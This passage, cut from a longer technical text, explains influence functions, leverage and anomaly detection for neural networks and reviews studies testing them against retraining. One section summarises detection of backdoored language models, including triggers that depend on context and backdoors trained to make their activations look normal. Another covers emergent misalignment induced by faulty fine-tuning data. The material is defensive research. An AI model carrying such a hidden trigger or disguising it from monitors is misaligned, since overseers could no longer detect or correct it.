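| Simulated sine curves, linear regression | 89.5% / 89.6% | 3.77 / 3.77 | 5.2 / 3.3 |
| Diabetes, linear regression | 89.9% / 90.0% | 188 / 189 | 6.1 / 5.6 |
| Computer activity, linear regression | 89.9% / 89.9% | 21.7 / 21.7 | 18.9 / 18.8 |
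| Superconductors, linear regression | 90.2% / 90.2% | 57.9 / 58.0 | 12.0 / 12.2 |

Weighting adds almost no width, but it also changes very little on the three real data sets. Fadnavis suggests using it when the standard deviation of the leverages exceeds their mean. In the computer activity data, the standard deviation is 2.96 times the mean, yet weighting barely changed the gap. Adding a small model of how noisy the labels are in different regions cut the gap to 7.5 points. Leverage accounts for uncertainty about the parameters, but most of the unevenness here came from label noise.

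Weighting matters more when there are nearly as many parameters as training points, because the leverages are then large. In simulations with 300 training points, weighting cut the gap from 12.4 to 3.3 points with 270 input variables but did not reduce it with 15. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain. For simulated data with constant noise, Fadnavis reports that the gap fell from 4.5 to 0.1 points in one experiment and from 3.9 to 3.5 in another.

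### Far from the data but low leverage

Leverage can miss an input that is nothing like the training data. If an activation function is flat at that input, small changes in the weights barely affect the output, so the gradient and the leverage are close to zero.

One unit with one weight is enough to show this. Suppose $w = 1$ and the training inputs are 1, 2 and 3. The table gives the leverage of three inputs for a linear unit, a ReLU unit and a tanh unit.

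| Input | $wx$ | $\max(wx, 0)$ | $\tanh(wx)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 7.14 | 7.14 | $3\times10^{-14}$ |
| -10 | 7.14 | 0 | $3\times10^{-14}$ |

For the ReLU unit, the gradient is $x$ when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. At the input -10, the unit is off and predicts 0, and a small change in $w$ would not change that prediction. The leverage is therefore zero, and the variance formula correctly gives zero variance, but the prediction can still be badly wrong. If the true relation is $y = x$, the ReLU unit fits all three training points perfectly, but its prediction at -10 is wrong by 10.

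More damping doesn't help, because it only lowers leverage. An output bias helps somewhat, because its gradient is always 1. But if we add a bias and a fourth training input at -1, the inputs -1 and -10 have identical gradients, so both get a leverage of 0.7.

Large networks behave similarly. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) rotated images or added noise to them and found that the signal reaching the later layers shrank as the images became less familiar. Across eight data sets, predictions tended to move towards the constant that would best fit the training labels if the network ignored its input. Exceptions included adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to mislead the network.

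Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, built a detector on the same tendency. It flags inputs with *small* gradients, the reverse of a leverage alarm. The gradients come from a loss that compares the classifier's output with equal probabilities for every class, so they also shrink when the classifier is unsure. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about leverage.

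The most direct evidence concerns Mahalanobis distance, which is closely related to last-layer leverage. It measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, scaled by how much features vary within classes. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that in many networks this distance rises with the length of the feature vector, whether or not the input is familiar. Plain black or other single-colour images often produce short feature vectors and are accepted as normal. For one ImageNet classifier with 87.1% accuracy, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 58.2% of images from unfamiliar classes. A slightly less accurate classifier, whose feature lengths varied less, accepted only 31.3%.

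They fix this by scaling every feature vector to length 1 before computing the distance, which improved detection across 44 ImageNet models. We could do the same with gradients, but the score would no longer be a prediction variance, and a gradient of exactly zero can't be scaled to length 1. It is simpler to flag unusually low leverages as well as high ones, and to run a second check on the raw input or the features of an early layer.

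### Can trusted data account for the behaviour?

Leverage measures how much a prediction would vary with the weights. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, ask instead whether it would vary together with the model's behaviour on trusted examples. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect a set of trusted inputs on which the model behaves normally.
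2. Make many slightly altered copies of the network by taking noisy gradient steps that stay close to the trained weights.
3. Record each copy's loss on the new input and on every trusted input, using the original network's predictions as the labels.
4. Correlate the new input's losses with those of each trusted input, and average the correlations. A low average signals an anomaly.

To first order, the covariance between the losses on a new input $x$ and a trusted input $z$ is

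$$\nabla\ell(x)^\top(\beta H_T + \gamma I)^{-1}\nabla\ell(z),$$

where $H_T$ is the Hessian of the loss on trusted data, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how far the copies stray. This is a damped influence function, applied to examples that need not come from the training set.

A correlation ignores the length of the gradients, so an input with a small gradient can still look unusual. Suppose a network has two weights that vary independently and equally, and the trusted gradients all equal $(1, 0)$. New inputs with gradients $(0.01, 0)$ and $(0, 0.01)$ both have very low leverage, but the first has a correlation of 1 with the trusted data and the second has a correlation of 0.

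Distance in feature space compares the activations that two inputs produce, while functional attribution compares which weights their outputs depend on. An input's activations can look ordinary even when its output depends on weights that no trusted input relies on.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the input. For language models, they compared it with Mahalanobis distance with and without normalisation, TED (which uses topological features of the activations) and an autoencoder (which measures how well the activations can be reconstructed). The table gives each method's AUC for telling triggered prompts from ordinary ones. "Early" and "late" mean after 1,024 and 4,096 examples of backdoor training.

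| Model and trigger | Distance | Normalised distance | TED | Autoencoder | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, fixed phrase, early | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B, fixed phrase, late | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, fixed phrase, late | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2B, trigger depends on context | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
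| Gemma 2B, disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

In the last row, training had also pushed the activations on triggered prompts to resemble normal ones.

One test rated detectors on image classifiers with 5% of the training data poisoned. The rating rewards blocking triggered images and penalises lost accuracy on clean ones. Attribution averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and data set, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. With only 0.1% poisoned, attribution scored 0.63 and the best existing defence 0.59. Each detector's threshold was set to maximise its rating on the test images, which nobody could do in practice, so all the detectors would probably do worse in real use.

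For ordinary unfamiliar images, attribution has no clear advantage. When images were scored one at a time, a simple nearest-neighbour distance between features beat it in all four comparisons. On images similar to CIFAR-10, for example, the nearest-neighbour AUC was 90.6%, compared with 86.5% for attribution. Attribution is also far slower, taking about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2B, compared with 0.1 seconds for the feature-based methods. Lyons Keenan and colleagues sensibly suggest screening everything with a fast detector and using attribution only on the inputs it flags.

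The trusted set can be small, since 50 images gave an AUC of 0.988 in one test, but it has to be clean. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUC of the best-performing variant fell from 0.997 to 0.878.

### Setting the threshold on held-out data

Training points can't supply the threshold, because each one has pulled the fit towards itself, so their leverages run lower than those of ordinary new inputs. The threshold should come from held-out inputs, which need no labels if the score is leverage:

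1. Set aside $n$ ordinary inputs from the same source as the inputs in use, and keep them out of training.
2. Compute their leverages with the final model and the chosen $\lambda$, and sort them.
3. Choose a false alarm rate $\alpha$, and use the value ranked $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$ from the smallest as the threshold.
4. To catch inputs that switch units off, split $\alpha$ between the two ends and add a lower threshold at rank $\lfloor \alpha(n+1)/2\rfloor$. The upper one then moves to rank $\lceil(1-\alpha/2)(n+1)\rceil$.
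5. Try the thresholds on inputs that should trigger an alarm, including blank images, corrupted files and examples from classes the model has never seen.
6. Repeat the procedure whenever the model or the source of its inputs changes.

Fadnavis recommends flagging inputs above the 99th percentile. With 500 held-out inputs and $\alpha = 1\%$, a one-sided threshold is the 496th smallest value. The ranking argument behind conformal intervals guarantees that an ordinary new input exceeds this threshold at most 1% of the time, on average over possible held-out sets. The true rate for any one held-out set will usually be between about 0.4% and 1.8% with 500 inputs, and between 0.8% and 1.2% with 10,000.

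As with label errors, the number of cases that people can review should determine $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 1%, a service that handles a million ordinary inputs a day would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day. The false alarm rate doesn't show how many unusual inputs go unflagged. Only step 5 measures that, and only for the kinds of unusual input it includes.

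## Testing the scores against retraining

We can calibrate an outlier alarm with a held-out set alone. But to check whether certain training points strongly influence a prediction, we have to change the training data, retrain, and see whether the prediction changes as expected.

An influence score can fail in three ways. It can be inaccurate, as in the five-point example, where the estimated effect of removing the point at 10 on the prediction at 6 is 0.18 but the true effect is 2.2. The ranking can be unstable, so that the top ten training points change when we retrain the same model with a new random seed. Or the score can be accurate but measure the effect of a different change from the one the reader is interested in, such as changing a point's weight rather than its label.

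Retraining shows whether the scores are accurate, and scoring a second trained model shows whether their ranking is stable. A score can pass both checks and still estimate the wrong change. The only way to prevent this is to state the intended change before computing anything.

### Running the test

1. Pick the test predictions and the quantity to track, such as the loss or the logit.
2. Pick training points or groups to remove: some from the top of the ranking, some from the middle and some at random.
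3. Record the predicted change for each removal. For a group, this is usually the sum of its members' scores.
4. Retrain without each point or group.
5. Retrain several times with nothing removed, to measure how much the results vary anyway.
6. Plot the actual changes against the predicted ones, and compare their signs, sizes and order.

"Retrain" in step 4 can mean several things, and a score can do well on one and badly on another.

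| Kind of retraining | What stays the same | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-started refit from the trained parameters | The starting solution | How the current solution shifts when the data change |
| One fresh run with a new seed | The model and training settings | Very little, because one run can't separate the removal from chance |
| Averages over many fresh runs, with and without the points | The model and training settings | Whether the points matter in a typical run |
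| Rerun with the same seed and data order | Everything except the removed points | How this particular run would have gone |

Influence functions describe a shift in the current solution, so a warm-started refit is the fairest test of the formula. Averages over fresh runs are a better guide for cleaning a data set before training a new model.

If the network had not converged, a warm-started refit needs to be compared with a control trained for the same number of extra steps on the full data, instead of with the original network.

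### What a rank correlation leaves out

The linear datamodelling score (LDS) compares the outputs predicted from the scores with the actual outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data. It is the rank correlation between the two across subsets, usually averaged over many test predictions. A value of 1 means the predicted order of the subsets is exactly right, and random guessing would give 0 on average.

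Ranks contain no information about size. The table shows what happens to the five-point prediction at 6 when we remove each point in turn.

| Input removed | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 | 0.103 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.033 |
| 3 | -0.064 | -0.082 |
| 4 | -0.200 | -0.250 |
| 10 | 0.176 | 2.200 |

The two columns have the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. The ordinary correlation is 0.79. $R^2$, which also penalises errors in size, is only 0.004 because the estimate misses nearly all of the one large change. An analyst using the estimates to find the largest effect in either direction would pick the point at 4 instead of the point at 10.

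The LDS is also a weak test of the top of a ranking. A random 1% of the data contains any given training point only one time in a hundred, so a method can order random subsets well and still put the wrong ten points first. The score is noisy when there are few subsets. With 12 subsets, unrelated predictions produce a rank correlation beyond ±0.3 about a third of the time.

### Does influence break down in deep networks?

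Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) published an early challenge to influence scores, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They started with Iris, a data set of 150 flowers, and networks small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. They removed training points one at a time, retrained from the trained parameters after each removal, and compared the predicted and actual changes in loss at the test point with the highest loss.

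The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. The loss curved more sharply in the deeper networks, which may explain part of the decline, since a linear estimate is less accurate where curvature is high.

They then moved to larger networks and images. The table gives rank correlations for the 40 most influential training images.

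| Network | MNIST, worst test image | MNIST, median test image | MNIST, worst, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, worst test image | CIFAR-10, worst, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

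Agreement is clearly worse in the largest networks than in the smallest. Weight decay had a less consistent effect. It improved agreement for every network on MNIST but reduced it for VGG13 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each correlation comes from a single test image, and 40 unrelated pairs would often give a correlation of 0.16 or more in either direction, so small differences between rows mean little.

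The choice of training points also affects the result. In the small convolutional network, the estimates were good for the 100 most influential images but much worse for 100 images at the 30th percentile of the scores. Some of that drop is unavoidable because the scores of the lower-ranked images are close together, so the same absolute error changes their order more. Even for the top images, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

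On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 for both of the test images they tried. When they then continued training for two epochs with nothing removed, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. These changes could hide the effect of removing one image. Such drift would lower a correlation only if it differed between refits, and the measured effects did vary a lot.

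Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) replied in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* that the validation procedure was partly at fault. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width, which is a good reason to distrust a trend reported without repeated runs.

But their experiment differed from the original in that they computed influence for the last layer only and refitted only that layer. With the earlier layers frozen, the refit is a convex problem however deep the network is, which removes much of the difficulty that depth might cause. A non-significant result also doesn't show that there is no effect.

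Their other two criticisms are stronger. They show two plots of predicted and actual changes that both have a rank correlation of about 0.85, although the values match apart from their scale in one and differ widely in the other. They also tracked the test loss during warm-started refits. It settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, a sign that the network had left the minimum the influence formula describes.

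On larger image networks, Epifano and colleagues found the same poor agreement as Basu and colleagues. They conclude that there is no evidence that influence-based explanations are inaccurate, but a faulty test can't show that the explanations are accurate either. They say they could not determine where or why the procedure fails. Bae and colleagues had already partly explained the failure by showing that their estimates matched the proximal Bregman response function far better than they matched either kind of retraining.

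### Effects smaller than the variation between runs

Removing one training point changes its weight by $1/n$, which is 0.0067 for Iris and 0.000017 for the 60,000 digits in MNIST. The effect of one removal therefore tends to shrink as data sets grow, but the random variation between training runs may not.

Suppose the test loss varies between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, and removing a point shifts its average by $\delta$. If we average $m$ runs with the point and $m$ without it, the difference has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$. For the shift to be at least twice the standard error, we need

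$$m \ge \frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.001$, that is 3,200 runs of each kind. If we trained only one model of each kind and the variation were Gaussian, the measured change in loss would have the wrong sign 49% of the time. A low correlation between influence scores and results from a single retrained model may therefore not be evidence that the scores are wrong.

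Removing points in groups makes the effect easier to detect. If 100 points each shift the loss by 0.001 in the same direction and their effects add up, the total is 0.1, and one run of each kind is enough. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 0.01, and we need 32 runs of each kind.

Another way to save runs is to use the same ones for every training point, as Feldman and Zhang did with their 2,000 models.

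### Influence as a hypothesis test

*f-INE* argues that, when training is random, even a precise average can't rank training points for every purpose. In its example, removing point A raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run, while removing point B raises it by 1 percentage point in one run out of ten and has no effect in the other nine. The average gain is the same, but someone who trains once should remove A, while someone who trains many times and keeps the best model should remove B.

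Existing scores also vary from run to run. In one demonstration, the researchers trained a network on MNIST twice, swapping only the order of the first two images of one class. The same image received a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later.

*f-INE* instead defines influence by how easily someone could tell, from a test result, whether the training data had included a point. A decision rule for this can make two kinds of error. It can wrongly conclude that the point was missing, with probability $\alpha$, or fail to notice that it was missing, with probability $\beta$. The score is

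$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching value on a standard normal curve. This is the distance between two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, one for each version of the training data. If $\alpha$ is 5%, a point with $\mu = 2$ goes unnoticed 36% of the time, and a point with $\mu = 0.1$ goes unnoticed 94% of the time.

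In general, the trade-off between the two errors is a curve, and the curves for two points can cross. *f-INE* proves that when training consists of many small, nearly identical steps, the curve approaches one that $\mu$ describes completely, much as sums of many random quantities approach a normal distribution. In that case, $\mu$ alone is enough to rank the points.

Measuring $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so the algorithm uses one run and an auxiliary model. After each epoch, it compares the test point's gradient with the gradients of two random batches, one that includes the training point and one that doesn't. It subtracts the auxiliary model's values to remove the general trend, then measures how distinguishable the two sets of comparisons are.

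This is a large shortcut, because the calculation never uses a model trained without the point. The algorithm also keeps the largest value of $\mu$ across all decision thresholds, which tends to overstate weak influences.

The main test used the language model Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on instructions that included 50 slanted examples about Joe Biden or abortion. *f-INE* ranked more than 60% of the Biden examples in the top fifth of the data, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. Its scores also varied less across three training runs, with a standard deviation relative to the mean that was 64% lower on average.

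The recovery of planted examples is stronger evidence than stability, which proves little on its own because a score based on the length of each example would also be perfectly stable. None of these tests involved removing the top-ranked examples and retraining the model.

### Accurate for one run, useless for the next

MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, avoids random variation by fixing the seed and data order. *MathaMAGICal*, published in November 2026, tested MAGIC on language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters as they learned arithmetic from scratch. The training data mixed web text with synthetic calculations. The 200 test problems required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in training.

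Attribution over the full run failed. At 86 million parameters, the values in the backward calculation grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each of 30,518 steps. This compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, beyond the single-precision limit of about $10^{38}$, so 44.7% of the scores were not finite. Clipping the calculation made all the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 on two seeds. With 12 subsets per seed, neither value can be distinguished from guessing.

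Short stretches of training worked much better, though not in every setting. The table covers the 86-million-parameter model, with text divided into blocks of 512 tokens (words or parts of words).

| Training steps attributed | Blocks per step | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 512 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| 100 | 128 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 256 | -0.08 |

The number of steps and the batch size often changed together, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed. The optimiser mattered too. With no damping in its update rule, the scores overflowed even on a short stretch, while a tiny amount of damping gave an LDS of 0.96. Much heavier damping, intended to stabilise attribution over the full run, stopped the model from learning any arithmetic.

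On the larger model, four 100-step stretches had median scores between 0.86 and 0.99. A plain gradient dot product, tested on two of the four, reached only 0.21 and 0.13. This precision required holding everything else fixed. In the earliest stretch, removing 1% of the blocks typically changed the test loss by only 0.08%, a difference that random variation between fresh runs could easily hide.

The rankings did not carry over to other runs. When the researchers changed the batch size, optimiser or damping and scored the same blocks again, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was between -0.01 and 0.09. Changing the seed gave correlations of 0.00 to 0.08. Even scores that are almost perfect for the run that produced them can therefore be useless for choosing individual blocks for the next run.

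Patterns across whole types of data were more stable. Worked examples, which show each step of a calculation, made up more than twice their expected share of both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks. To test how each type of data affected the skill, the researchers deleted one type at a time and trained the larger model for eight more epochs.

| Data deleted | Problems solved out of 200 |
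|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Isolated arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Calculations in words | 144 |
| The same number of random blocks | 148 |

Treating "harmful" examples as safe to delete would have removed many worked examples, but the model failed to learn the skill when all worked examples were deleted. The scores correctly described small changes over 100 steps, not the deletion of a type of data for eight epochs. The result for worked examples also partly reflects format, because they were the only training data in the same layout as the test.

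### Do the top-ranked examples contain what the model learned from?

People who look up influential examples usually want to find the text that taught the model something. *Under the Influence*, also from November 2026, tested this by controlling what the model could have learned from. For each grammatical or factual property, the researchers followed three steps:

1. Remove every training sentence that contains the property, as far as a filter can find them.
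2. Train one model on all the data and another on the filtered data. Keep only the test items that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
3. Score the training sentences for those items, and count how many of the top ten contain the property.

The models had the GPT-2 architecture, trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The grammatical tests used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability:

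- **Quantifiers after "there":** "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- **Polarity items:** "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".
- **Wh-questions:** "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"
- **Reflexives:** "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".

To isolate the property, they ranked each training sentence by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. They compared plain gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, three approximations that all normalise the gradients. The baseline was BM25, a standard keyword search that does not use the model.

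The table gives results for the largest models. The last four columns show the percentage of the top ten sentences that contained the property.

| Property | Accuracy with full / filtered data | Test items kept | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% / 91.3% | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 | Below K-FAC |
| Polarity items | 86.0% / 54.0% | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 | Below K-FAC |
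| Wh-questions | 58.7% / 44.5% | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 | Similar to K-FAC |
| Reflexives | 75.0% / 49.9% | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 | 100 |

Keyword search scores perfectly on reflexives mostly because of how the test is built. The two sentences in each pair differ only in the reflexive pronoun, so subtracting one search score from the other leaves only the pronoun's contribution. The filter also finds reflexives by matching words, so it counts any sentence the search returns as a success.

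For facts, the researchers used statements that link two names, such as a country and its capital. They kept only those whose names appeared together in at least ten training sentences. Even with the best method, at most 35% of the top ten sentences contained both names for a model trained on a general collection of public text, and at most 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. These rates are far above chance, since there were five million candidate sentences. Keyword search did worse than the best influence method for both models.

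Many of the remaining sentences were less directly relevant. For the reflexive in "the boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could also help, because it links a pronoun to the same noun. For facts on Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. A model may well learn from single mentions, for instance that Paris is a common answer to questions about capitals. So a high influence score for a sentence that doesn't state the fact is not necessarily an error.

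Other results suggest that surface similarity accounts for part of the recovery. When K-FAC found sentences with the right property, they usually contained the same word as the test sentence (96% for reflexives and 79% for polarity items). For reflexives and wh-questions, recovery was only slightly higher on items the model had learned from the removed sentences than on other items. The difference should be larger if the scores mainly reflected what the model learned from those sentences.

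The subtraction also makes the task easier than it would be in ordinary use, where nobody has a matching incorrect sentence to subtract. Without the subtraction, recovery stayed about the same for quantifiers, wh-questions and facts, but fell substantially for polarity items and reflexives.

The factual results are less certain because filtering had little effect. On Wikipedia, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filtered model missed 261 facts that the full model got right, but it also got 158 right that the full model missed. The researchers attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. The gains could also be random variation, since the two models saw their data in different orders and the researchers trained each only once. If so, some of the 261 losses may also be due to chance, and the top-ranked sentences could not be expected to explain them.

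The grammatical filters were imperfect too. In a manual check, the filter for quantifiers after "there" caught 78% of the relevant sentences, and the filter for wh-questions 62%. Some sentences that counted as failures may therefore have contained the property. The filtered model's 91.3% accuracy on quantifiers could also come partly from examples the filter missed.

Some details of the computation also changed the rankings. In a small comparison, correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues left the order of the sentences almost unchanged, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. Processing the test items in batches, a common way to save time, produced correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the other versions. Recovery in the top ten was still at most 6 percentage points below the best version's, so versions with similar recovery rates can rank the sentences quite differently.

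The study shows that the removed sentences mattered as a group. The researchers did not retrain without the top-ranked sentences that lacked the property, so the study does not show whether those sentences mattered. That experiment would distinguish indirect evidence from false leads.

### Replacing the loss with a concept

An explanation based on the loss for one response depends on that response's exact wording, but someone investigating why a model flatters its users probably cares about flattery in general. *Concept Influence* (February 2026) therefore changes the quantity that the influence function explains.

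It starts with a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer that represents a concept, for example a direction that separates "evil" responses from ordinary ones. If $a(x)$ is the list of activations for a test input $x$, then $v^\top a(x)$ measures how strongly the concept is present. Giving training point $j$ more weight changes this measure at the rate

$$-\,\nabla_\theta\big(v^\top a(x)\big)^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_j.$$

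Only the first gradient differs from ordinary influence, so the computation takes about as long: 1,170 seconds for 1,000 training examples, compared with 1,161.

Two approximations avoid parameter gradients. Projection difference compares the concept's strength in the training response with its strength in the model's own response to the same prompt, and takes 142 seconds. Vector filter measures the concept's strength only in the training response, and takes 57 seconds. But it can flag examples that resemble what the model already writes, and training on those would change the model little.

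*Concept Influence* tests all four methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow faults, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The researchers took four data sets in which half the examples were faulty, removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model, and had another language model rate how evil the retrained model's responses were. The paper reports that its own method worked best on all four data sets for Qwen2.5-7B, and that the fast approximations matched ordinary influence in many settings.

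This kind of test suits data cleaning because it measures the result the user wants instead of the accuracy of each score. But faulty examples are easier to find when they make up half the data, so the benefit could be smaller on an ordinary fine-tuning set.

The usefulness of the scores also depends on how well the direction $v$ captures the intended property. If $v$ tracks hostile wording instead of harmful intent, the method can correctly identify the examples that made the model's wording hostile but miss those that contain polite, harmful advice. Measuring $v^\top a(x)$ again after retraining would not reveal this problem, but a separate judge of the model's responses can, provided it does not also confuse hostile wording with harmful intent.
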